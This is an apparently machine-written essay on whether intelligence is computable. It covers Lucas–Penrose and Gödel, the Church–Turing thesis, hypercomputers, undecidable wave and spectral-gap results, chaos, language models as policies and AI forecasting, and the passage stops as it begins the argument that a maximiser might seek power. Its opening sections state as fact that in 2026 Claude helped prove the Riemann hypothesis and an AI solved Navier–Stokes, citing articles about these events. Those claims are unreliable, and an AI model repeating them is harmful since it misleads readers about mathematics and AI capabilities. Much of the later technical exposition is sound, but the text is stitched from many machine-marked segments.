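In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most are general proofs. About 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

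The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed it the day after the announcement.

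These results show that algorithms can, in practice, do research mathematics at the highest level, so anyone who thought Gödel's theorem meant that computers would never be creative mathematicians was wrong.

They don't settle the question of principle, because Lucas and Penrose never denied that a machine could prove any particular theorem that people can prove in a formal system, and a Lean proof is a proof in a formal system. The Riemann hypothesis has the same logical form as a Gödel sentence, since it is equivalent to the statement that a certain program searching for a counterexample never stops. Before November, it seemed possible that the hypothesis was true but unprovable by accepted methods. Now we know it was provable, so proving it never required a power that algorithms lack. A program that went through every possible Lean proof in order would eventually have found a proof too,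 but Alpöge and Claude found one in a reasonable time.

No list of theorems could settle whether minds are algorithms. A language model can write out the same argument about itself that Lucas made about people, declaring itself consistent and concluding that its own Gödel sentence is true. Few people would accept this as proof that the model surpasses every machine.

The way the models work supports one of the replies to Lucas. OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Like human mathematicians, the models make false claims and correct them, so their claims don't form a consistent formal system to which Gödel's theorem would directly apply.

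### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why it is true.

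The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had described this situation in *After Math* two months earlier, after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can explain and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping what made the theorem true. AI has made it possible to have a logical proof without an intelligible one. They conclude that AI had given mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

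Three days after that announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it almost always required new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. They fear that if true-or-false verdicts are produced in bulk, solving problems will no longer be a good measure of progress in understanding.

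Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it can't work out which questions they need to ask, so they can't simply get the answers from someone else. This argument is persuasive as long as people are the ones asking, but it is weaker if machines also learn to choose good questions.

Some mathematicians expect the gap to close. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already explained an AI proof of a weaker relative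 of the Riemann hypothesis.

The declaration does not support Penrose, although he too emphasises understanding. He thinks mathematicians need an incomputable kind of understanding to recognise certain truths. The medallists care about what people gain from a proof, whoever or whatever finds it. They object to rewarding a model simply for each verified theorem, because it then earns the full reward even for a proof that nobody can read. Developers could also reward clear explanations, although machines can check correctness much more easily than clarity.

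## Whether physical reality can be reduced to algorithms

Penrose's argument requires an incomputable process in the brain. Such a process anywhere in nature would threaten the claim's fifth premise, that the agent's world is computable. People often defend this premise by citing the Church–Turing thesis, but writers use that name for at least three claims, only one of which is well established.

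### Three claims that share a name

The original Church-Turing thesis is about people. It states that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules with pencil and paper. According to Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rules must be exact and finite in number, give the result in finitely many steps, and take no insight or ingenuity to follow.

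The physical thesis, as the physicist David Deutsch proposed it in 1985, is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised by finite means. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) explains that by "perfectly" he meant that the computer's inputs and outputs follow the same probabilities as the system's. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but this affects only the speed of the simulation, not which functions are computable. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, had argued in 1980 for a narrower version, which covers machines made of separate parts, with a minimum size for the parts and a maximum speed.

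The strongest claim is that the world is itself a computation. Konrad Zuse, Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram suggested that the universe is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells, like the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. If they are right, the physical thesis is true, but it could also be true if they are wrong, just as a computer can simulate the weather without the weather being a computer.

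The evidence for the original thesis is very good. Church, Turing and others defined step-by-step procedures in very different ways, yet all their definitions picked out the same functions. Some writers, including the AI pioneer Allen Newell in 1980, have taken this agreement as evidence that no machine of any kind can do more than a Turing machine. Copeland calls this the "equivalence fallacy". All the definitions describe what a person can do by rote, so their agreement is not evidence about a machine whose basic operations no person could perform.

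It is easy to mistakenly infer the physical Church-Turing thesis from the original one. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes finding a related error in his own encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence, which inferred from the original thesis that computers can reproduce mental processes. *Hypercomputation* points out that we would learn nothing about the universe from discovering whether the original thesis was true. The physical thesis therefore needs evidence from physics.

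### Machines that would compute more

A hypercomputer is a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The simplest design is a Turing machine that takes one second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two seconds. The procedure that approximates the halting function by answering "no" unless the program has stopped would therefore reach its final answer within two seconds.

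By its 145th step, this machine would have to complete a step in less than 5 × 10^(−44) seconds, which is shorter than any time that current physics can describe. Other designs have similar difficulties:

| Design | How it would go beyond a Turing machine | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating machine | completes infinitely many steps in two seconds | unlimited speed |
| Shrinking machines | each builds a smaller, faster copy of itself | parts smaller than atoms, without limit |
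| Computer near a rotating black hole | runs forever, while an observer on another path receives its answer in finite time | suitable spacetime, unlimited matter and no breakdowns, ever |
| Neural network with exact weights | the endless digits of one weight contain the answers | unlimited precision, and weights that are themselves incomputable |

Piccinini discusses most of these designs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, and concludes that nobody has shown that any hypercomputer could be built and would work reliably. He distinguishes a bold physical thesis, which covers every physical process, from a modest one, which covers only processes that someone could use to compute. To use a process this way, people must be able to read its inputs and outputs without error, choose the question, repeat the process, and say in advance what rule connects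 the answers to the questions. Piccinini finds the modest thesis plausible. Copeland says it is an open, empirical question whether a real machine could exceed Turing's limits. These views are compatible, because the main evidence for the modest thesis is that every computer built so far obeys it.

### A wave with an incomputable height

Some equations of physics have incomputable solutions, and these are harder cases for the bold thesis. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave whose starting shape is computable but whose later shape is not.

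A simplified version uses a spherical wave that starts at rest and travels at speed 1. If its starting height at distance r from the centre is f(r), the standard wave equation in three dimensions gives the height at the centre at time t as

u(t) = f(t) + t · f′(t)

Here f′ is the slope of the starting wave. The slope matters because ripples from every direction arrive at the centre together. A ripple that is a thousandth of a unit high but has a slope of 1 can produce a height of 1 at the centre.

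We can number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each program n that stops, we add a ripple to the starting wave. At distance 1, the ripple has a height of zero and a slope of 2^(−n). If the program stops after T steps, the ripple is no higher than 2^(−n−T) anywhere.

1. The starting wave is computable. To find its height to within 2^(−k), a machine runs the first k programs for k steps each. It can ignore all the other ripples, because together they are less than 2^(−k) high.
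2. At time 1, the height at the centre is the sum of the slopes, which is the sum of 2^(−n) over all the programs that stop.
3. In binary, the nth digit of this number is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that could compute the number to any precision would therefore solve the halting problem.

The construction needs arbitrarily fine ripples. A program that stops after a million steps adds a ripple less than 2^(−1,000,000) high, and no wave in water or air can have a ripple that small, because water and air consist of molecules. Nobody could read the result either, because that would require measuring a height to infinitely many digits. A computer can produce the first 20 digits, since they concern only 20 programs and fit in a short table.

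The result also depends on what counts as a computable starting wave. A stricter definition requires a description that gives the wave's energy accurately. Energy depends on the wave's slopes, so the description can't leave out fine, steep ripples. Pour-El and Richards showed that if the starting wave is computable in this sense, the later wave is too.

### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest-energy state to the next one. The gap affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can take a description of how neighbouring particles interact and always determine whether the material has a gap.

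They considered particles on a square grid, with the same interactions everywhere, so that three finite tables of numbers describe the whole material. It counts as gapped if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap stays above some fixed size as the grid grows without limit. It counts as gapless if the possible energies form a continuous range starting from the lowest one. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about such a material:

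1. For each number n, one can choose interactions so that the material's lowest-energy state contains a record of a universal Turing machine running on input n. The digits of n appear in the strength of one of the interactions.
2. Another interaction adds an energy cost if the machine stops. With only one copy of the machine, this cost shrinks towards zero as the grid grows.
3. Cubitt and colleagues therefore add a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. Each square has its own copy of the machine. If the machine stops, every large enough square adds a cost, and the total grows without limit.
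4. They combine this material with one that is known to be gapless. If the machine stops, the cost pushes the gapless part out of reach and leaves a gap of at least 1. If it runs forever, the whole material is gapless.

An algorithm that could always detect the gap would therefore solve the halting problem. Particular cases can still be easy, and physicists have proved that several well-known models are gapped or gapless.

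The infinity here is the size of the grid. A program can calculate the energies of any finite grid, given enough time. But if the machine stops only after 10^100 steps, a grid could look gapless at every size anyone will ever examine and still be gapped at a larger one. A real sample has a finite number of atoms, so its energies are computable.

The proof also depends on interactions of exactly the right strength. Later work extended the theorem to particles in a line, and *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) tested how robust that version is. In its construction, special particles divide the line into segments, and each segment runs a copy of the machine. The energy that favours these divisions is at most 1/2^(2^w) for a segment of length w, which is less than a billionth when w is 5. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia show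 that raising the energy of each dividing particle by an arbitrarily small amount makes the problem decidable, because a computer then only has to check lines up to a certain length. The original theorem still holds, because it is about all possible interactions, and the people who proved it also argued that some other small changes leave it intact. But a physicist who measures interactions with any error can't know that a material is one of the undecidable cases.

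*Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) argues that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some kind of infinity. These proofs show that mathematical models of nature contain undecidable problems, but not that nature does. This is right, but it doesn't establish the physical thesis either, because some of these infinities may exist in nature if space is continuous and physical quantities have endless digits.

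### Chance

Quantum theory gives only the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next second. Suppose that each second a device prints 1 if it detects a decay and 0 if it doesn't. If it ran forever, its output would almost certainly be incomputable, because there are infinitely many programs but a larger infinity of possible sequences. A finite random sequence is also unlikely to be the output of a much shorter program. There are 2^1,000 possible results of 1,000 coin tosses but fewer than 2^900 programs shorter than 900 bits, so the probability that any of those programs prints the actual result is less than 2^(−100).

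If quantum events are truly random and the bold thesis requires a machine to reproduce the outcomes of random processes, the thesis is almost certainly false. Deutsch's version requires only the right probabilities, as does Legg and Hutter's definition of a computable environment. The device doesn't threaten the modest thesis either, because nobody can use it to answer a question of their choosing. Piccinini cites Turing's remark that a machine with a random element can do more than one without, but adds that this doesn't mean it can compute more.

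The probabilities may not be exactly computable either. They depend on physical constants such as decay rates, and if a constant can be any real number, there is probably no program that prints all its digits. But for any chosen number of digits, there is a program that stores and prints them. Such constants are therefore a problem for the physical thesis only if it requires one program that works at every precision, rather than allowing a different program for each precision. The difference has no practical consequences, because even the best atomic clocks are accurate to only about 18 digits.

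### Chaos

A process can be unpredictable without being random or incomputable. For example, the rule x → 2x mod 1 uses only simple arithmetic. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, then repeats those four values endlessly.

But any error in the starting number also doubles at each step. An uncertainty of 2^(−40), which is less than a trillionth, grows to cover the whole range from 0 to 1 after 40 steps, making the forecast worthless. Predicting 40 steps further ahead requires 40 more binary digits of the starting number, or about 12 decimal digits. The calculation remains easy, so the difficulty is in measuring the starting number.

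Computers can get this wrong simply because of rounding. The usual format for decimal numbers stores 0.1 with 53 significant binary digits, which makes it slightly too large. Repeatedly applying the rule to this stored number gives exactly 0 after 55 steps, and the result stays at 0. A program that stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 gives the correct cycle forever.

The rule can produce something incomputable only if it starts from an incomputable number. In binary, each step moves all the digits one place to the left and removes the first. If the nth digit of the starting number is 1 when program n stops and 0 when it doesn't, then after n − 1 steps the result is at least one half exactly when program n stops. But the starting number already contained all of this information, and nobody could set up a physical quantity with those endless digits.

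Chaos therefore limits forecasts of particular events more than it limits simulation. A simulated climate will have different storms from the real one next year, but it can have the right number of storms in the right seasons. Someone simulating a brain could similarly aim to reproduce the kinds of things a person would do, without predicting exactly what one person will do on a particular day.

### Whether undecidability rules out a simulated universe

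Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity, from which space and time would emerge, has to be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
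2. Some truths in its language therefore have no proof in it. Some of these are physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a black hole.
3. Reality must therefore include something that isn't algorithmic. They represent it by a "truth predicate", which marks statements as true without deriving them from the axioms.
4. Any simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out.
5. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

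Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that this confuses what one can prove about a process with what the process can do. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a short program can run any pattern step by step without determining this. A simulated universe could work in the same way. To rule it out, one would have to show that getting from one moment to the next in nature requires the answer to an undecidable question.

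This objection is decisive against step 4. Redden wrongly suggests that the Church–Turing thesis is why nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be possible, when the original thesis has no bearing on that. But the objection doesn't depend on that mistake.

Step 2 is also weak. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statements about whole numbers are unprovable, but Faizal and colleagues give no reason to think that statements about a black hole's state are among them. According to the standard entropy formula, a black hole of finite size has only finitely many possible internal states, so a program could list them all.

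They also appeal to a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which they wrongly take to mean that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. If n is a number with a trillion random digits, the statement "n = n" is extremely complex but trivial to prove. Chaitin's theorem is that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above some limit.

The argument for step 3 relies partly on Lucas and Penrose's claim that human understanding goes beyond algorithms, and partly on undecidable problems such as the spectral gap. Lucas and Penrose's argument is unsound for reasons unrelated to physics, and the undecidability of the spectral gap requires infinite systems. Nobody has measured a quantity and shown it to be incomputable.

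Even if physics were incomputable, step 5 would not follow. Fredkin suggested that any computer simulating our universe would be in another universe, whose physics we can't examine. Turing's limits might not apply there. The argument's failure is not evidence that we live in a simulation.

*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) distinguishes decidability from provability. A problem is decidable if some Turing machine answers every case correctly, and a statement is provable in a theory if it follows from the axioms in finitely many steps. Any single yes-or-no question is decidable because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer, though people may have no way to prove which one does.

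### Whether the universe is a computation

Zuse, Fredkin and Wolfram's proposal requires nature to be discrete at the smallest scale. Space, time and every physical quantity would come in steps, and the continuous motion in our current theories would be an approximation. Piccinini accepts that this is testable in principle, but finds little positive evidence for it. He suspects that its supporters are attracted by the idea of exact computer models, and questions whether nature has to allow such models.

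Quantum mechanics is a further difficulty for the idea that the universe is a simple grid of cells that interact only with their neighbours. Describing n particles that can each be in two states takes up to 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, so it can still do the calculation, and quantum mechanics is no obstacle to the physical thesis. But it is hard to see how such a grid could produce the same behaviour. Some physicists, such as Seth Lloyd, therefore propose that the universe is a quantum computer. Piccinini thinks this may only restate quantum mechanics, without making any new predictions.

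Supporters often add that the world consists of computation, with no hardware underneath. This reverses the usual view that physical objects carry out every computation. Piccinini knows of no plausible explanation of how abstract differences between 0 and 1 could give rise to mass, heat or colour. The premise that the world is computable doesn't depend on such an explanation, because it requires only that a program could give the right probabilities.

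### The steam-engine governor

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used an 18th-century device, James Watt's governor, to question whether minds are computers. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam. If it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

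An algorithm could do the job of Watt's governor by measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to turn the valve, turning it and starting again. The governor itself has no such sequence of steps, because its arms and the engine affect each other all the time.

A program can still simulate it. At a steady speed of ω radians per second, arms of length l settle at an angle θ from the spindle, where

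cos θ = g / (l · ω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39° at 48 turns per minute and 57° at 57 turns per minute. Similar equations describe how the arms move between these positions. The governor's behaviour is therefore computable to any useful precision, although the governor doesn't seem to compute anything.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use this example to separate the claim that someone can model a system with an algorithm, which is about our knowledge of the system, from the claim that the system carries out an algorithm, which is about how it works. They defend only claims of the first kind and leave open whether minds go beyond what Turing machines can do. They also report that an algorithmic governor would work much worse than Watt's mechanical one, because Watt's responds immediately.

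The governor is a good example of a system whose behavior is computable but which doesn't compute. It is still consistent with the view of an agent as a function, because that view concerns only how the agent responds to its inputs. A fast enough digital controller could have nearly the same function as the governor.

### Whether a rock runs every program

If being describable by an algorithm were enough to make something a computer, everything would be a computer. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 as "0" and 11 and 13 as "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps flipping a bit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalised this in 1988, arguing that we can label the states of any ordinary object so that it runs any given finite program without inputs or outputs. John Searle similarly held that whether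 something computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

If they were right, saying that a brain or a laptop runs a particular program would mean nothing, since a rock would run it too. Copeland objected that Putnam's labels are fitted to the program's results, which someone has to work out first. Someone using a rock to multiply two numbers would have to know the answer before labelling the rock's temperatures.

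Chalmers replied that a real computer must also behave correctly in situations that don't arise. If the circuit had started with a 1, it would have switched to 0. But a rock at 10 degrees warms up only because it is morning, and would cool down in the evening. Chalmers also requires separate physical parts for the separate parts of the program's state. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, with a rule for what follows each one. A memory chip follows all those rules because its parts can vary independently, while the rock goes through a single series of temperatures.

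Chalmers's conditions allow everything to compute something. He accepts that even a rock performs some simple computation, and considers this harmless because it isn't the computation that a brain or a laptop performs. *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation* (Kersten, 2026) reviews a recent attempt to draw a clearer boundary by saying what a laptop and a brain have in common that a bucket of water lacks. Anderson and Piccinini's main condition is that the physical state must reveal no more about the next steps of the computation than its label does. The rock fails this test because a temperature of 10 degrees shows that it is at the start of the sequence, whereas the label "0" could mean the first step or the third.

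### Simulating something and being that thing

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that such conditions don't make computation an objective feature of the world. Someone still has to choose which physical states to distinguish, where the system ends and what its states stand for. What a component in a computer chip computes, for example, depends on what its voltages stand for as well as on the voltages themselves. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The component computes "and" if high means 1 and low means 0, but "or" if high means 0 and low means 1.

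They conclude from this that running the right program can't be enough for consciousness, because consciousness doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. They borrow Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and they compare a program to a map, which is different from the place it describes. They think adding cameras and motors wouldn't change this, because the cameras only give the program more numbers. In their view, consciousness depends on a physical organisation like that of living things, though they allow that an artificial system might have it.

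Their argument seriously challenges the view that consciousness consists of computation, but it has much less force against the view that intelligence is a computable function. Swapping the labels on the component changes what we call its operation, but not its output voltage. A chess computer would make the same moves and win the same games whatever we called its internal states. Although simulated rain isn't wet, a simulated calculation gives the right answer, and a simulated plan can work. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, a good enough simulation of it has that ability too.

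The forum post *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* makes a similar argument about claims that a language model isn't writing music, only predicting text. It argues that if one can easily use a machine that does either task to do the other, asking which of them the machine is "really" doing is meaningless. A commenter objects that two tasks rarely match so exactly. A video-game engine takes shortcuts that produce convincing light in ordinary scenes but go wrong with unusual arrangements of mirrors and glass. Someone who thinks of the engine as simulating light will make bad predictions about those scenes. So knowing how a machine produces its behaviour can be useful even to someone who cares only about the behaviour.

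### How much of this AI needs

A program on an ordinary computer has computable behaviour whether or not the physical thesis is true. Engineers design chips so that small variations in voltage make no difference and each pattern of 0s and 1s determines the next. If incomputable processes existed elsewhere in the world, they could affect the program only through its inputs, and its response to any given input would still be computable.

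Engineers don't need to simulate a brain exactly to match human abilities. Nerve cells work amid constant random noise, so an ability that depended on the fiftieth digit of some voltage would fail even in a living brain. Human intelligence therefore probably doesn't rely on endless precision like that in Pour-El and Richards's wave. Noise doesn't rule out an incomputable process that is robust against it, such as the one Penrose proposes, but there is no evidence for one.

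Even if the brain relied on an incomputable physical process, a person's behaviour would still be computable in the strict sense, because a finite table could cover a lifetime. But an ordinary computer might have no feasible way to reproduce that behaviour. Suppose a brain contained a device that could determine whether any program of up to 1,000 bits stops. A table of its answers would need about 2^1,000 entries, and no general method could fill it in. Engineers could still try to build the same device into a machine.

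The premise that the world is computable matters more in theories such as Legg and Hutter's, which score an agent only on computable environments. If physics were incomputable, the score would leave out the real world. Legg and Hutter expect computable approximations would still work well, and the success of weather forecasts and engineering software suggests they are right for many purposes.

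## What the claim supports as a foundation for AI and for AI safety

Engineers want to know how to build AI, forecasters want to know how capable it can become, and safety researchers want to predict what a finished system will do. The view of intelligence as a computable function partly answers the engineers' question. It helps forecasters and safety researchers less, because their questions depend on facts about particular machines and how people train them.

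### A language model as a policy

A language model is a computable function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A computer calculates these probabilities by doing arithmetic on the input and the model's weights, which are the numbers that developers adjust during training.

Another program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Some tokens form messages to a person, and others form commands, such as a request to run code. The result of a command comes back as more tokens. The sequence is therefore a history of actions and observations, and the model's probabilities are a policy. The harness has to leave something out when the history exceeds its maximum length.

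We can't infer from this description whether the model's actions have a high expected return. That depends on training, and only some stages of training optimize for expected return.

| Stage | What developers adjust the weights to do | Maximises expected return? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | predict the next token in a huge collection of text | no |
| Instruction tuning | predict the tokens of good example replies | no |
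| Reinforcement learning | raise the average score of the model's own outputs | approximately |
| Use | nothing, because the weights usually stay fixed | no |

In pretraining, the model's error on each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for a probability of 1/4. Suppose that after the words "I'd like a cup of", the text continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average error of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gives "tea" 99% and "coffee" 1% has an average error of 2 bits. Pretraining therefore favours a model that matches the frequencies in the text.

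Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best. If graders give "coffee" 0.6 points and "tea" 0.4, a model that matches the original frequencies averages 0.46, and one that always answers "coffee" averages 0.6. In a typical method, the model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above average more probable and the others less probable. For example, if two of four attempts at a maths problem are right, training strengthens the tendencies that produced those two.

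Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. The best policy is then a compromise:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means one rescales the results to add up to 1, and β is the strength of the penalty. In the drinks example, the best policy outputs "coffee" 54% of the time if β is 0.2 and 96% of the time if β is 0.05. With a strong penalty, a model trained with reinforcement learning is still partly an imitator.

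The text in pretraining is already fixed, so the model can't reduce its prediction error by influencing what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a token can increase a much later reward by leading to a better answer. This difference remains even if we call the negative of the prediction error a reward and say that pretraining maximises it, just as every policy maximises something.

Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of language model training, which often include artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have started to use more compute than pretraining. Maximising expected return therefore describes language model training more accurately than it did a few years ago.

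### Prediction plus planning

Genewein and colleagues use the theory of AIXI to explain why this way of building AI might go a long way:

1. AIXI combines a predictor with a planner.
2. In principle, the predictor can do most of the work.
3. A large network that minimises its prediction error over enough different sources of data could, in principle, approach AIXI's predictor.
4. Pretraining on text from the internet is a limited version of this, because the text covers an enormous range of tasks.
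5. Adding planning, such as a search through possible continuations, should turn the predictor into a general agent.

Step 3 works because a network can learn to act like a Bayesian reasoner without anyone programming it to. Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses, and half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. After one head, the coin is probably of the first kind, and the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. No other prediction has a lower average error, so training pushes the network towards it. With more varied data, the network has to infer which of many possible sources is producing the data, as AIXI does.

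Genewein and colleagues point out three weaknesses of current models, including limited continual learning and difficulty with very long histories. AIXI updates its beliefs after every observation, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed in use, and what the model learns during a task is lost when the history is deleted, unless someone saves it. AIXI also uses its whole history, however long it gets.

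Planning is the third weakness. AIXI searches through every possible future, but exhaustive search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. Progress has come from ways of ignoring most possibilities, and the theory includes no method for finding such ways. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much of the required planning current agent software does, and how much models learn to do through reinforcement learning.

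They also mention a problem with learning to act by watching others. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a model is trained on records of experts who knew where it was. In these records, the prize is always behind the door the expert opens. A model that doesn't know where the prize is might choose the left door at random and then treat its own choice as if an expert had made it. It would become almost certain that the prize is there, although the true probability is 50%. Training the model on the consequences of its own actions can correct this, which is one reason to add reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues say newer models have improved on this and related problems, but they don't know whether the improvement will continue.

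The argument gives engineers a reason to expect that better predictors will make better agents. It gives them little help in choosing a network, dataset or planning method, and those choices determine whether a system works.

### Whether prediction is the basis of intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, gives prediction an even larger role. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, he argues that general AI arrived when developers began to pretrain language models on unlabelled text and let people interact with them. A language model can attempt any task that someone can describe, and he thinks that is all generality means. He compares the change to the arrival of ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer, in 1945. Computers have become far faster since then, but he regards this as a difference of degree.

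He also argues that learning a narrow task well enough involves learning the general one. A powerful enough network trained only to read handwriting would learn to continue a philosophical argument if its training data included enough handwritten philosophy, because knowing what a writer is likely to say next helps to decipher an unclear word.

This is a good explanation of why learning to predict text produces so many abilities. But a network learns only what lowers its error on its training data. For example, a network trained only on handwritten postcodes would learn nothing about philosophy, however large it was.

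Prediction can supply most of an agent's knowledge, but the agent also needs a standard of success to decide what to do, and that has to come from somewhere else. A perfect predictor of chess games between beginners would play like a beginner if it made the moves it predicted. To get stronger play from it, someone has to supply a goal, either by asking it to predict a grandmaster's moves or by using its predictions to search for winning moves.

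### Forecasting superhuman AI

The human level isn't special on Legg and Hutter's scale, and AIXI is at the top. Policies better than any human's therefore exist, at least for a reference machine that doesn't favour humans. But it doesn't follow that anyone can find such a policy or run it fast enough to be useful.

Genewein and colleagues make a more practical argument. If developers build one program as capable as a typical person, they can run millions of copies, speed them up and share what each copy learns with the others. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a person. The argument uses computability only in the everyday sense that people can copy a program and run it on a faster machine.

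Their forecasts rest on measured trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective computation by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. If the trends lasted ten years, effective computation would grow ten-billion-fold. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed task to fall by a factor of at least four each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

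No theorem about computable functions implies that these trends will continue. The known limits on computation don't make forecasting much easier either. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light, the energy computation requires, the time physical experiments take and uncomputable problems. They concede that it is hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligent system could, for example, cure ageing.

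Anyone who wants to prove that such AI is impossible has to identify a property that general intelligence requires, not just one that humans happen to have, and then show that no feasible program can have it.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) tries to meet the first of these demands. Bakshi lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and keeps a requirement only if at least two independent lines of evidence support it. One requirement is that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world as well as to other symbols. Bakshi argues that the requirements belong to different levels of description, none of which reduces to another. He concludes that making models larger can't be enough, because progress at one level doesn't by itself bring progress at the others.

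This conclusion doesn't follow, because one training process could satisfy several of Bakshi's requirements at once even if no single science could explain how. Similarly, moving a pen can create a contract, even though nobody can define a contract in terms of physics, since people can also make one with a handshake or a mouse click. Bakshi concedes that some requirements may turn out to be reducible to others, or that designs already under development may meet them. He also makes five predictions and says what result would refute each, so his argument is easier to test than most.

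Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible obstacle, which co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw data. For example, it seems very unlikely that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could work out general relativity.

This worry is reasonable, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had only those texts didn't discover relativity either. The discovery took more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and experiments. A fair test would let the model make observations and build on its own results. Recent AI proofs show that models can go beyond what people already know in mathematics, but they don't settle whether models can form new concepts in physics. Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues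 think large groups of AI systems might still become superhuman. But if new concepts need testing against the physical world, progress might be no faster than the experiments.

### Why a maximiser might seek power

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI treat it as a maximiser of expected return. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

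1. A highly capable AI system will act to maximise the expected total of some quantity over a long period.
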